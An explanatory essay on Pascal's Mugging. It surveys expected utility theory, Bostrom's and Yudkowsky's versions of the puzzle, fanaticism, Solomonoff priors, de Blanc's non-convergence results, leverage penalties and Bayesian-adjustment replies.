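# Pascal's Mugging: why people refuse to follow expected utility theory, and what the refusal shows about goals taken from a theory

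## What is Pascal's Mugging, and why does expected utility theory say to pay?

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when the results are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum and, for example, promises quadrillions of days of happiness in return, or threatens to kill more people than there are atoms in the universe if refused. The stranger offers no evidence and is almost certainly lying. Yet expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, seems to recommend paying, because even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest, multiplied by a large enough prize, is worth more than the small sum. Hardly anyone would pay, even among people who accept the theory.

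The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned it into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that a person should bet on God because the reward is infinite if God exists. The mugging reaches a similar conclusion using only finite numbers, which makes it harder to dismiss.

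### Expected utility

The theory needs two kinds of number. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 (no chance) to 1 (certainty). It records how confident she is, and she can have one even where no statistics exist, as with a stranger's honesty. A utility is a score for how good an outcome is for her, and her utility function is the whole scale of such scores. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the act's possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

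EU(act) = (probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

The theory's instruction is to choose the act with the highest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is, by her estimate, 60 per cent. Staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their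 order, and one sufficiently large utility can determine the result even when its probability is low.

Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Decision theorists now mostly take it to measure preference, and they can work out a person's utilities from her preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok scores 3/4 if she is indifferent between a certain trip there and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Preferences need not be selfish, so the scale can also include other people's lives, as it does in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging.

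A utility function is bounded if no outcome can score above some fixed number. With a bounded function, a second quadrillion happy days may still add something to the first, but the additions shrink so that the total never passes that limit. A utility function is unbounded if, for any number, some possible outcome scores higher. Each outcome can still have a finite score, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest. For threats, the matching question is whether scores have a lower limit.

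### Why the theory has such a hold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, describes expected utility theory as "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", meaning rationality in the choice of means to one's ends. It also lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to the theory. Much of the theory's standing rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They began with four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among gambles:

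- Completeness: she can compare any two options, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for her, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when the same chance of some third thing C is mixed into both.

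The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. A person whose preferences meet the conditions therefore chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, even if she does no calculations and has never heard of utility.

Each axiom has critics. Continuity seems wrong to many people when A is death, because it implies that they would accept some small chance of dying to gain ten dollars. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and crossing carries a small chance of death.

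Transitivity has a more direct defence. Suppose a woman finds a pear at least as good as an apple and a plum at least as good as a pear, yet strictly prefers the apple to the plum. She starts with an apple. A trader offers her a pear for the apple, then a plum for the pear, and she accepts both trades. He then offers the apple back for the plum and a few cents, and she pays because she strictly prefers apples to plums. She now has the apple she started with and less money, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call a series of trades a money pump if the agent finds each one acceptable but together they leave her with a sure loss. They have built related traps for people who violate Independence. The idea behind all of them is that if a trader can take someone's money this way, her preferences must contain a mistake by her own standards.

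These arguments require only that a person's preferences be coherent. They do not settle what she should want, how confident she should be in a stranger, or whether her utilities have an upper limit, and a mugger exploits what they leave open.

### 3^^^^3 lives

Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The idea is that our world is a computer simulation and the mugger has access to the machine that runs it.

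The arrow notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows stack the exponents into a tower, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the tower-building, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. It has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe (roughly 10^80). Four arrows can be explained with a sequence that begins with 3 and in which every later number is a tower of threes as high as the number before it. The second number is 7,625,597,484,987, the third is 3^^^3, and the number in position 3^^^3 is 3^^^^3.

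The number is enormous, but a few lines of code can define it. This matters because Yudkowsky assumes a standard formal way of assigning starting probabilities, the Solomonoff prior, which gives a hypothesis less weight the longer the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability. The mugger's story has a minute probability because its program has to include an outside world with unlimited computing power and a wizard in contact with it. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to the program's length. If the mugger puts in a fifth arrow and this adds eight bits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of 256, while the number of lives at stake rises by a factor too large to write out. In Yudkowsky's terms, the utility can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

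He illustrates the mismatch with a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. The Bible has some three million letters, so the fraction is about 1 in 10^3,000,000. We can check its effect on a much smaller number, 3^^4, which is a tower of four threes and has more than three and a half trillion digits. Multiplying 3^^4 by the fraction removes about three million of those digits, fewer than one in a million. The number in the mugger's threat is vastly larger than 3^^4, so the fraction makes even less difference to it.

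If killing a person counts for even a little on an unbounded scale, and each further death counts as much as the last, the expected harm from refusing the mugger outweighs the loss of five dollars. Yudkowsky posed the puzzle for an AI built to reason this way. He wrote that he himself would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom's version replaces the threat with a promise and uses figures small enough to follow easily. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times its value. He tells the mugger there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, which would be a good bet at those odds.

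Pascal, who has 10 livres in his wallet, can sensibly answer that the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. He might give a 1-in-1,000 chance to a promise of 100 livres, but a much lower chance to a promise of 20,000, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. If his credence drops fast enough as the offer rises, no offer is worth taking.

The mugger then changes the currency. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" with magical powers, able to deliver any finite amount of money or of utility. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion (10^15). The mugger asks a second question: how likely is it that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make tonight, however extravagant? Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Only now does the mugger name his price. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal,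 and they agree to call this 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, since 10^-16 × 10^16 = 1. The mugger, feeling generous, offers 1,000 quadrillion:

10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 utils, for a cost of 1 util.

Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over his wallet.

A thousand quadrillion days is about 200,000 times the age of the universe. By Pascal's own estimate, he would lose his money and get nothing in all but one of every 10 quadrillion such encounters.

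Before making the offer, the mugger checks Pascal's commitments. Pascal confirms that his utility function is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good for him as 1,000. He also rejects risk aversion (a dislike of gambles beyond what their expected utility justifies) and temporal discounting (counting a good for less because it comes later). The mugger says he doesn't necessarily need to know about the last two, but knowing makes things easier.

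He is right, with some qualification. Suppose Pascal discounted the future, so that each year of happy days counted 1 per cent less than the year before. Even an endless run of happy days would then add up to only about 100 years' worth, far too little to justify paying at odds of one in 10 quadrillion. But the mugger claims he can provide any kind of utility, so he could promise something far better than an ordinary happy day, and promise it for tomorrow. Or suppose Pascal disliked long shots so much that he squared each probability before multiplying, a weighting that the philosopher Lara Buchak has discussed. His 10^-16 would become 10^-32, and the mugger would have to offer 10^34 utils to make the deal look as good as before. He can do that easily, because he only has to name a larger number. Stopping him would take a much more extreme aversion to risk.

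Unbounded utility is the one commitment the mugger checks that he cannot do without, because a ceiling on utility stops him. If no outcome could be worth more than a billion utils to Pascal, then at his stated credence no promise could have an expected utility above one ten-millionth of a util, and Pascal would keep his wallet.

Pascal also agrees to give a single credence for promises of every size before he has heard the mugger's promise. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), a sequel to the dialogue, Pascal balks at this. He compares it to a game of naming the higher number, which whoever goes second can always win.

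Pascal's particular figures don't matter, as long as his credence that the mugger will deliver is above zero. If that credence is p and the wallet is worth 1 util, handing it over has the higher expected utility whenever the promised prize is above 1/p utils. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) describes a gang that asks each victim for their utility function and credence, then offers a prize large enough to meet this condition. When a friend warns Pascal that at this rate he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, he takes it as good news, because it means even more expected utility. The argument doesn't strictly need a mugger. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that a passer-by who has said nothing might, with some minute probability, be a magician who would reward the gift of a wallet. By the same reasoning, Pascal should walk up to strangers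 and give them his money.

### The Wager and the St Petersburg game

Both stories have older relatives, and some of the standard replies to those do not carry over.

In Pascal's Wager, the prize for betting on God, if God exists, has infinite utility. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so the bet beats every finite alternative, however doubtful the bettor is. But the same arithmetic gives infinite expected utility to much less likely ways of winning the prize. Suppose someone tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as simply betting on God, and so does a plan to bet on God only after winning a lottery with a million tickets. Hájek has argued on these grounds that the Wager is invalid, because even if all its premises are true, it gives no reason to prefer betting on God outright to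 these other plans. Infinite prizes also conflict with the Continuity axiom, which requires some probability of salvation, with nothing otherwise, to be exactly as good as one dollar. No probability is, because any chance of salvation is better than the dollar and no chance is worse. There are also many possible gods, some of whom might reward the opposite bet, and if every reward is infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

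The mugging avoids these arithmetic problems because its stakes are finite. Near the end of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal admits he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". A 50% chance of 10^18 happy days is therefore worth half as much as a certainty of them. Rival possibilities also do not automatically cancel. As Yudkowsky observes, if finite stakes are large enough, the slightest difference between two tiny probabilities is enough to tip the decision.

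The St Petersburg game is closer to the mugging, because every prize in it is finite. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and its name comes from the St Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
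|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| n | 1/2^n | $2^n | $1 |

Each row adds a dollar to the expected value of the game and the rows never end, so the expected value is infinite. A player who cared only about expected winnings should pay any finite fee to play once. Yet she would win four dollars or less three times out of four, and Hájek and Jackson reckon that most people would not pay more than twenty dollars. Daniel Bernoulli replied that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. His answer resolves the dollar version, but the paradox returns if the prizes are 2^n units of utility.

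The mugging differs from the St Petersburg game in two ways. In the game, the coin fixes the probabilities, while in the mugging the probability is only Pascal's guess about whether the mugger is honest. The game's infinite expectation comes from adding up an endless list of possible prizes, while Bostrom's mugger makes one offer with two possible results and an expected utility of 100.

Hiller and Hasan think that this makes the mugging a deeper problem than the St Petersburg game. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed that game because no bank could cover every prize, so anyone who offers it must be lying. His objection doesn't work against the mugging, because Pascal already thinks the mugger is lying and has allowed for it in his credence. But the contrast is less sharp than Hiller and Hasan suggest, because the objection does little against the original game either. As the Stanford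 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports, Hájek and Michael Smithson noticed that even a tiny credence in the bank's promise gives the offer an infinite expected utility. Hiller and Hasan make a better point when they note that the mugger's offer needs no coin or casino and could be made to anyone at any time.

The second difference, between one finite sum and an endless list, bears on whether the axioms already rule out unbounded utility. The encyclopedia's entry on St Petersburg says von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do, while Hájek and Jackson hold that the Continuity axiom is compatible with it. The answer depends largely on which gambles the axioms cover. If every gamble has finitely many possible prizes, each has a finite expected utility, and Continuity can hold even if utility is unbounded. If the St Petersburg game is included, Continuity fails for the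 same reason that it fails with salvation. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational, while others have kept them and stopped assigning such games a numerical expected value. But the mugger's offer has only two possible results, both finite, so someone could obey all four axioms over every gamble of that simple kind and still hand over her wallet.

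### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the general view behind such verdicts fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Hájek and Jackson give an example about charity. One donation is sure to save 1,000 people from malaria, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A fanatic must hold that the second donation is better if averting the catastrophe would save enough lives. A billion might be enough, since the expected number of lives saved would then be 100,000.

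Fanaticism is a claim about which prospects are better, and it makes no reference to expected utility, so a person can accept it for other reasons, as Wilkinson does. Someone who maximises expected utility can also reject it if her utility function is bounded, because past a certain point no larger V will make up for a smaller ε. Fanaticism does follow from what may be called naive expected utility theory, on which one should maximise expected utility using an unbounded utility function and one's plain credences, with no further safeguard. Given ε and v, choose a prize with a utility of at least 2v/ε, which must exist if utility is unbounded. The gamble then has an expected utility of at least 2v, compared with v for the sure thing. The proof fixes the probability first and then the prize, the same order in which Bostrom's mugger asks his questions.

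## Can the offer be refused by giving it a low enough probability?

Most people's first reply to the mugger is that the more he promises, the less they believe him. The philosopher Peter Baumann made this reply in *Counting on numbers* (2009), which appeared directly after Bostrom's dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. Like Pascal in the sequel to that dialogue, he compares the deal to a number-naming game that favours whoever goes second. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Baumann suggests that credence in the offer should depend on how much utility the mugger promises.

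### How fast must the credence fall?

Suppose the wallet is worth 1 util, and let p(u) be Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver u utils if he promises u. Pascal can refuse every offer if p(u) × u stays below 1 for every u. If p(u) falls too slowly as u rises, some large promise will still be worth more than the wallet. In the table, Pascal gives a promise of 1 util a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept. The columns show the expected utility of larger promises under three ways of lowering that credence as u rises.

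| Promised utils (u) | Credence falls as 1/√u | Credence falls as 1/u | Credence falls as 1/u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 10^-15 |
| 10^18 | 1 | 10^-9 | 10^-27 |
| 10^30 | 1,000,000 | 10^-9 | 10^-39 |

A credence that falls as 1/u protects Pascal against single offers but not against many at once. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, his credence in a promise of x happy days is 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise can be worth more than a millionth of a day to him. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2^x colleagues to silently promise the same number of days, whatever number x he was going to promise. The 2^x colleagues offset the 1/2^x, so every large value of x adds almost a millionth of a day to the total expected value, which is therefore infinite. It remains infinite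 even when Pascal, doubting the story about the Boss, divides it by 1,000 quadrillion. He avoids the problem by switching to a credence that falls roughly as 1/2^x. When the mugger asks him to justify the new formula, Pascal can only say that it fits his feeling that the offers are bad.

So the credence has to fall faster than 1/u, and Pascal needs a reason for this other than wanting to keep his wallet. If the mugger promises money, his limited means are such a reason, but one is harder to find if he promises magic, since someone who can create 10^18 happy days can presumably create 10^19. One commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* argued that a mugger has an incentive to exaggerate, so beyond a certain size the number he names is irrelevant. But if the number is irrelevant, the credence stops falling, and the mugger can make his offer more attractive by naming a larger one. Another commenter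 pointed out that even a 1/√(3^^^3) chance that he is telling the truth is far more than enough to justify handing over the wallet.

### The Solomonoff prior

When Yudkowsky posed the problem, he assumed the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It puts numbers on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. A hypothesis's prior probability, before any evidence, is proportional to 2^-K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. When evidence arrives, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

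A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior probability of about one in a million, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million to one brings it to roughly even odds. Evidence that strong is common. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a sequel to his first post, Yudkowsky describes someone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the result. She now believes the coin produced a sequence that she would have put at about a million to one against beforehand.

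The prior is also central to the theory of ideal agents. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of such an agent, starts from it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by this prior.

For most large numbers, the prior lowers the probability roughly as much as Pascal needs. Writing out a number u takes about log₂(u) bits, so a promise of u lives typically incurs a penalty of about 1/u on top of the penalty for the rest of the story. The exceptions are numbers like 3^^^^3, whose descriptions are much shorter than their digits, and the mugger can choose one of those. Yudkowsky grants that a promise of a googol lives (10^100) might fail. A full specification of the mugger's story could well take more than 332 bits, and 2^-332 is about 10^-100. But to offset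 a promise of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would need about a googol bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and one short sentence can define a googolplex.

Yudkowsky says he would give less than a 1-in-10^18 chance that a random person has the powers Bostrom's mugger claims, which is low enough to refuse the mugger's offer of 10^18 happy days. He thinks the real difficulty begins when the offer reaches about a googolplex.

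One could also change the penalty to count a program's running time and memory use. Solomonoff's prior depends on the program's length and ignores both, though a program that simulates 3^^^^3 people needs a great deal of each. Yudkowsky considered this change in 2007, calling it a hack that solves the problem but asking whether it was true. Someone who thought computations were less probable when they needed more time or memory might have to conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory.

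### Sums that do not converge

A steeper penalty on complexity would not help, and the trouble extends well beyond muggers. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

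- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. (A function is computable if some program can work out its value for any input.)
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and the probabilities don't shrink too fast as one goes down a numbered list of all programs. Some positive computable function of a program's place on the list gives a floor for its probability.
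- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute size stays at or above some unbounded computable function.

The Solomonoff prior satisfies the second assumption. So does any harsher penalty on complexity, provided a program could calculate it.

The proof compares the growth of a function B with that of computable functions. B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs on the list returns when run on k. B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n. If some computable function stayed above B from some point on, one could write a program that calculates that function's value at the program's own position on the list and returns a larger number, which contradicts the definition of B.

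De Blanc then builds a hypothesis from each record-holding program. In each, the environment behaves exactly as it has so far, but on input k it returns a result whose utility, positive or negative, is at least B(n) in size. The lower bound on the hypothesis's probability shrinks only at a computable rate, while the utility grows as fast as B. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1 util, positive or negative, to the expected utility of k, so the sum does not converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

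If no untried action has an expected utility, an agent can't use the theory to decide whether to pay, or to decide anything else, which is worse for the theory than a recommendation to pay. As Yudkowsky notes, the same prior works well for predictions, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1 and the contributions of complex hypotheses shrink toward zero. Utilities have no such limit. Experience can't rule out the hypotheses in the proof either, because they agree with everything the agent has observed.

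In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly, as AIXI does. He questions his own assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which is like supposing that a person cares about her perceptions of her family rather than the family itself. Without this assumption his theorem doesn't apply, though the expected utility sums may still fail to converge. He mentions other ways to make the sums converge, such as an uncomputable utility function or a smaller set of hypotheses, and thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to requiring a bounded function. It replaces AIXI's rewards with a general utility function, but requires the function to be continuous so that a best policy exists, and in that setting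 a continuous function is also bounded.

### The leverage penalty

De Blanc's proof depends on a computable lower bound on the probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that removes this bound. If 3^^^3 people exist and their fate depends on one person's decision, someone who doesn't yet know which person she is should give herself about a 1-in-3^^^3 chance of being the one who decides. In general, if a hypothesis has one person deciding the fate of N others, its probability should be divided by N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

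For example, suppose the mugger's story has a probability of one in a trillion (10^-12) before we apply the penalty. If he promises to save a googol lives, the penalty reduces the probability to 10^-112, and the expected number of lives saved is

10^-112 × 10^100 = 10^-12.

If he promises to save 3^^^3 lives instead, we divide the probability by 3^^^3 and then multiply by 3^^^3 lives, so five dollars still saves an expected 10^-12 lives. The same is true for any number he names. De Blanc's theorem no longer applies, because N can grow as fast as B does, and no program can compute a positive lower bound on probabilities that have been divided by N.

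The leverage penalty is not enough without the complexity penalty. If the chance of saving 3^^^3 people were exactly 1 in 3^^^3, paying the mugger five dollars would save one expected life, so the offer would still be worth accepting. The possibilities of saving 3^^^3 people, 3^^^3 + 1 people and so on would also each add one expected life, making the total infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalties, giving a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^-K/N, where K is its complexity in bits and N is the number of lives at stake. Multiplying by N lives leaves 2^-K, and these terms have a finite sum.

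Hanson's argument counts people, so it fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, who offers all the happiness to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests counting events instead. The day Pascal meets the mugger would then be one of 10^18, and unlikely to be the one on which all the rest depend. It is less clear how either version would apply to a mugger who promised a single hour of unimaginably intense happiness.

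### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's main worry about the leverage penalty is that someone who adopted it could never learn that she was wrong. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his listener replies that the chance he can do it is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky, but she still refuses. To be persuaded, she would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't. No human being can have such evidence, because the chance that her neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex.

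A few days later, a colleague shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive now could bring this about or prevent it. She therefore has to reject the equations.

Yudkowsky thinks the position is less hopeless than this suggests, because ordinary evidence can overcome the low prior if the stakes are no larger than the visible universe. Suppose the universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that whether it does depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. The eyes send the brain roughly a megabit per second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence, as long as few other beings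 in the universe have similar experiences.

With 3^^^3 people at stake, no evidence a person could observe would be enough to make the offer credible. In a population that large, enormous numbers of people would hallucinate a burning sky by chance, and almost everyone who believed they could save 3^^^3 others would be hallucinating.

Her behaviour, however, can still respond to what she sees. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/3^^^3, and the burning sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Her credence rises to 10^9/3^^^3, so she hands over the five dollars because paying now saves an expected billion lives. She would do the same if he had named a larger number, because only the strength of the evidence matters. But she is still almost certain that he is lying when she pays, and Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "a bit suspicious".

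He writes that he would react to the burning sky by deciding that his original probability had been a mistake. A person with well-calibrated credences should almost never find strong evidence for something she had singled out in advance and given a probability of 10^-100. If she does, she should question both the evidence and the prior.

The mugger has a good answer to this. If seeing the sky burn would convince you, then by Bayes's rule you must already give his claim a probability far above 1/3^^^3, because no evidence a brain could take in over a century is strong enough to make a claim that improbable believable. Multiplied by 3^^^3 lives, that probability means you should pay him now, before the sky burns. Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent but defends it on the grounds that people lack the computing power to work out everything their assumptions imply. They may therefore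 discover that a prior was wrong, but they have to see the evidence for this and not merely imagine it. That seems sensible for a person, but it is not yet a rule one could program into an AI, which is what Yudkowsky wanted, and he later described the problem as "wide-open".

### A prior from experience

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started from what people's actions usually achieve. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticises donors who take rough estimates of a charity's impact at face value. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred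 scored 4.88.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of actions. Suppose past experience gives a normal (bell-shaped) prior for how much good an action does, and the new estimate has a normally distributed error. The best guess is then an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

adjusted value = (prior mean/σ₁² + estimate/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

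where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ₂ that of the error. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims that paying him is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then reduces to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of a million becomes about a millionth. Someone who merely allowed a 99.99 per cent chance that the mugger's claim was worthless would still value the last offer at 100.

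This gives the verdict most people want and explains why a threat to harm one person deserves more attention than a threat to harm 3^^^3. But it depends heavily on the normal curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, points out that under Karnofsky's prior a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10^22 times less likely than the mean. It argues that nobody has grounds for such confidence, since some well-supported projects do have enormous stakes, such as a programme that spent about $100 million and ruled out an imminent asteroid impact on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs.

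Karnofsky says his analysis extends to log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal curve and very large values are much less rare than under a normal distribution. The formula does carry over, but the result can favour the mugger. Suppose a typical action is worth 1 unit, and the prior and the error are equally wide on the logarithmic scale. The best guess is then halfway between the prior and the claim on that scale, so a claim of 10^18 units shrinks to roughly 10^9, and a claim of 10^36 shrinks to roughly 10^18. The mugger therefore still gains by promising more, unless the error widens as the claims grow. The philosopher Toby Ord commented under Karnofsky's GiveWell post that even a log-normal prior is wrong for the mugger's case.

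Statisticians meet a similar problem when an extreme observation conflicts with everything else they know. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends fat-tailed priors for such conflicts. These priors penalise extreme values less, so the estimate follows the data. A fat tail on the errors has the opposite effect. In an experiment in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025), the researchers moved one data point steadily further from the rest. The fitted line followed it under a model with normal errors, but not under one with occasional very large errors. The mugger's claim might likewise reflect a real extreme impact or an extreme error, and which is more likely depends on whether the prior or the error distribution has the fatter tail.

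The more a mugger promises, the more likely the promise surely is to be a lie. But even if the mugger is almost certainly lying, the small remaining chance can still dominate the expected utility calculation if it falls more slowly than 1/u, where u is the utility promised. GiveWell met a version of this problem. According to its *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), extremely fat-tailed distributions produced unrealistically high means, so the analysis used medians. The size of the mugger's prize doesn't affect the median, but anyone who chooses by medians is not maximising expected value.

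Pascal could also distrust his own credences, since people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities. In a simple case from Russell, half the muggers Pascal might meet have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and half have a 10^-20 chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which. The average is about 5 × 10^-17, so when he guesses 10^-16, he should halve his estimate. This protects him from a mugger whose offer seems to be worth 1.5 utils, but not from one whose offer seems to be worth 100. When he guesses 10^-20, he should multiply his estimate by about 5,000, so he ought to be most willing to deal with the muggers who strike him as least trustworthy. In another of Russell's models, Pascal is prone to overestimate small probabilities. The discount can then be much larger, but it is always finite, so a large enough offer still succeeds.

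### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to consider the remote rewards Pascal might get for refusing. In their example, a stranger asks the mugger how likely it is that one of his companions will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he kept his wallet. The mugger calls this outlandish, but so was his own offer. Hiller and Hasan think the mugger has brought one remote possibility into Pascal's calculation and left out its counterpart. On their view, Pascal should pair each remote reward for paying with an equally likely and equally large reward for refusing. The pairs cancel, and Pascal keeps his wallet because he would like to have ten livres.

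They don't recommend ignoring small chances in general. For example, a frivolous drive has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and an even smaller chance of making it better. The two don't cancel, so the driver should take the difference into account.

But when the stakes are as large as the mugger's, the cancellation has to be almost perfect. Suppose Pascal gives himself a 10^-16 chance of the reward if he refuses, and thinks paying would raise that chance by one ten-thousandth of itself, or 10^-20. If the reward is 10^18 happy days, the increase is worth a hundredth of a day, and he can keep his wallet. If the reward is 10^24 days, the increase is worth 10,000 days, and he should pay.

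Yudkowsky raised this objection in his original post and sharpens it in *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose that, before he spoke, the mugger were exactly as likely to save 3^^^3 people as to kill them. For the two possibilities to cancel out, a killer would still have to be as likely as a rescuer to say he will save them, to about as many decimal places as 3^^^3 has digits.

Hiller and Hasan mention Yudkowsky's view in a note. Their stranger answers that Pascal has no reason to assign a greater expected value to one set of possibilities than to the other. But having no reason to favour either side doesn't show that their expected values are equal to trillions of decimal places. Pascal could also have a reason to pay, since people who promise a thing deliver it more often than people who have promised nothing. But as the stranger remarks, a being with the Boss's powers would hardly need to bother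 with Pascal's wallet. If that second consideration is stronger, Pascal refuses, but his refusal depends on a guess about a wizard's motives, and a very slightly different guess would lead him to pay.

Pairing also gives no definite answer when the sums fail to converge. Suppose paying could bring gains of 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and losses of the same sizes, all measured in expected utils. We can match each gain with the equal loss and get zero, or match each gain with the next smaller loss and get a surplus from every pair. We would need a further principle to decide which matching is correct.

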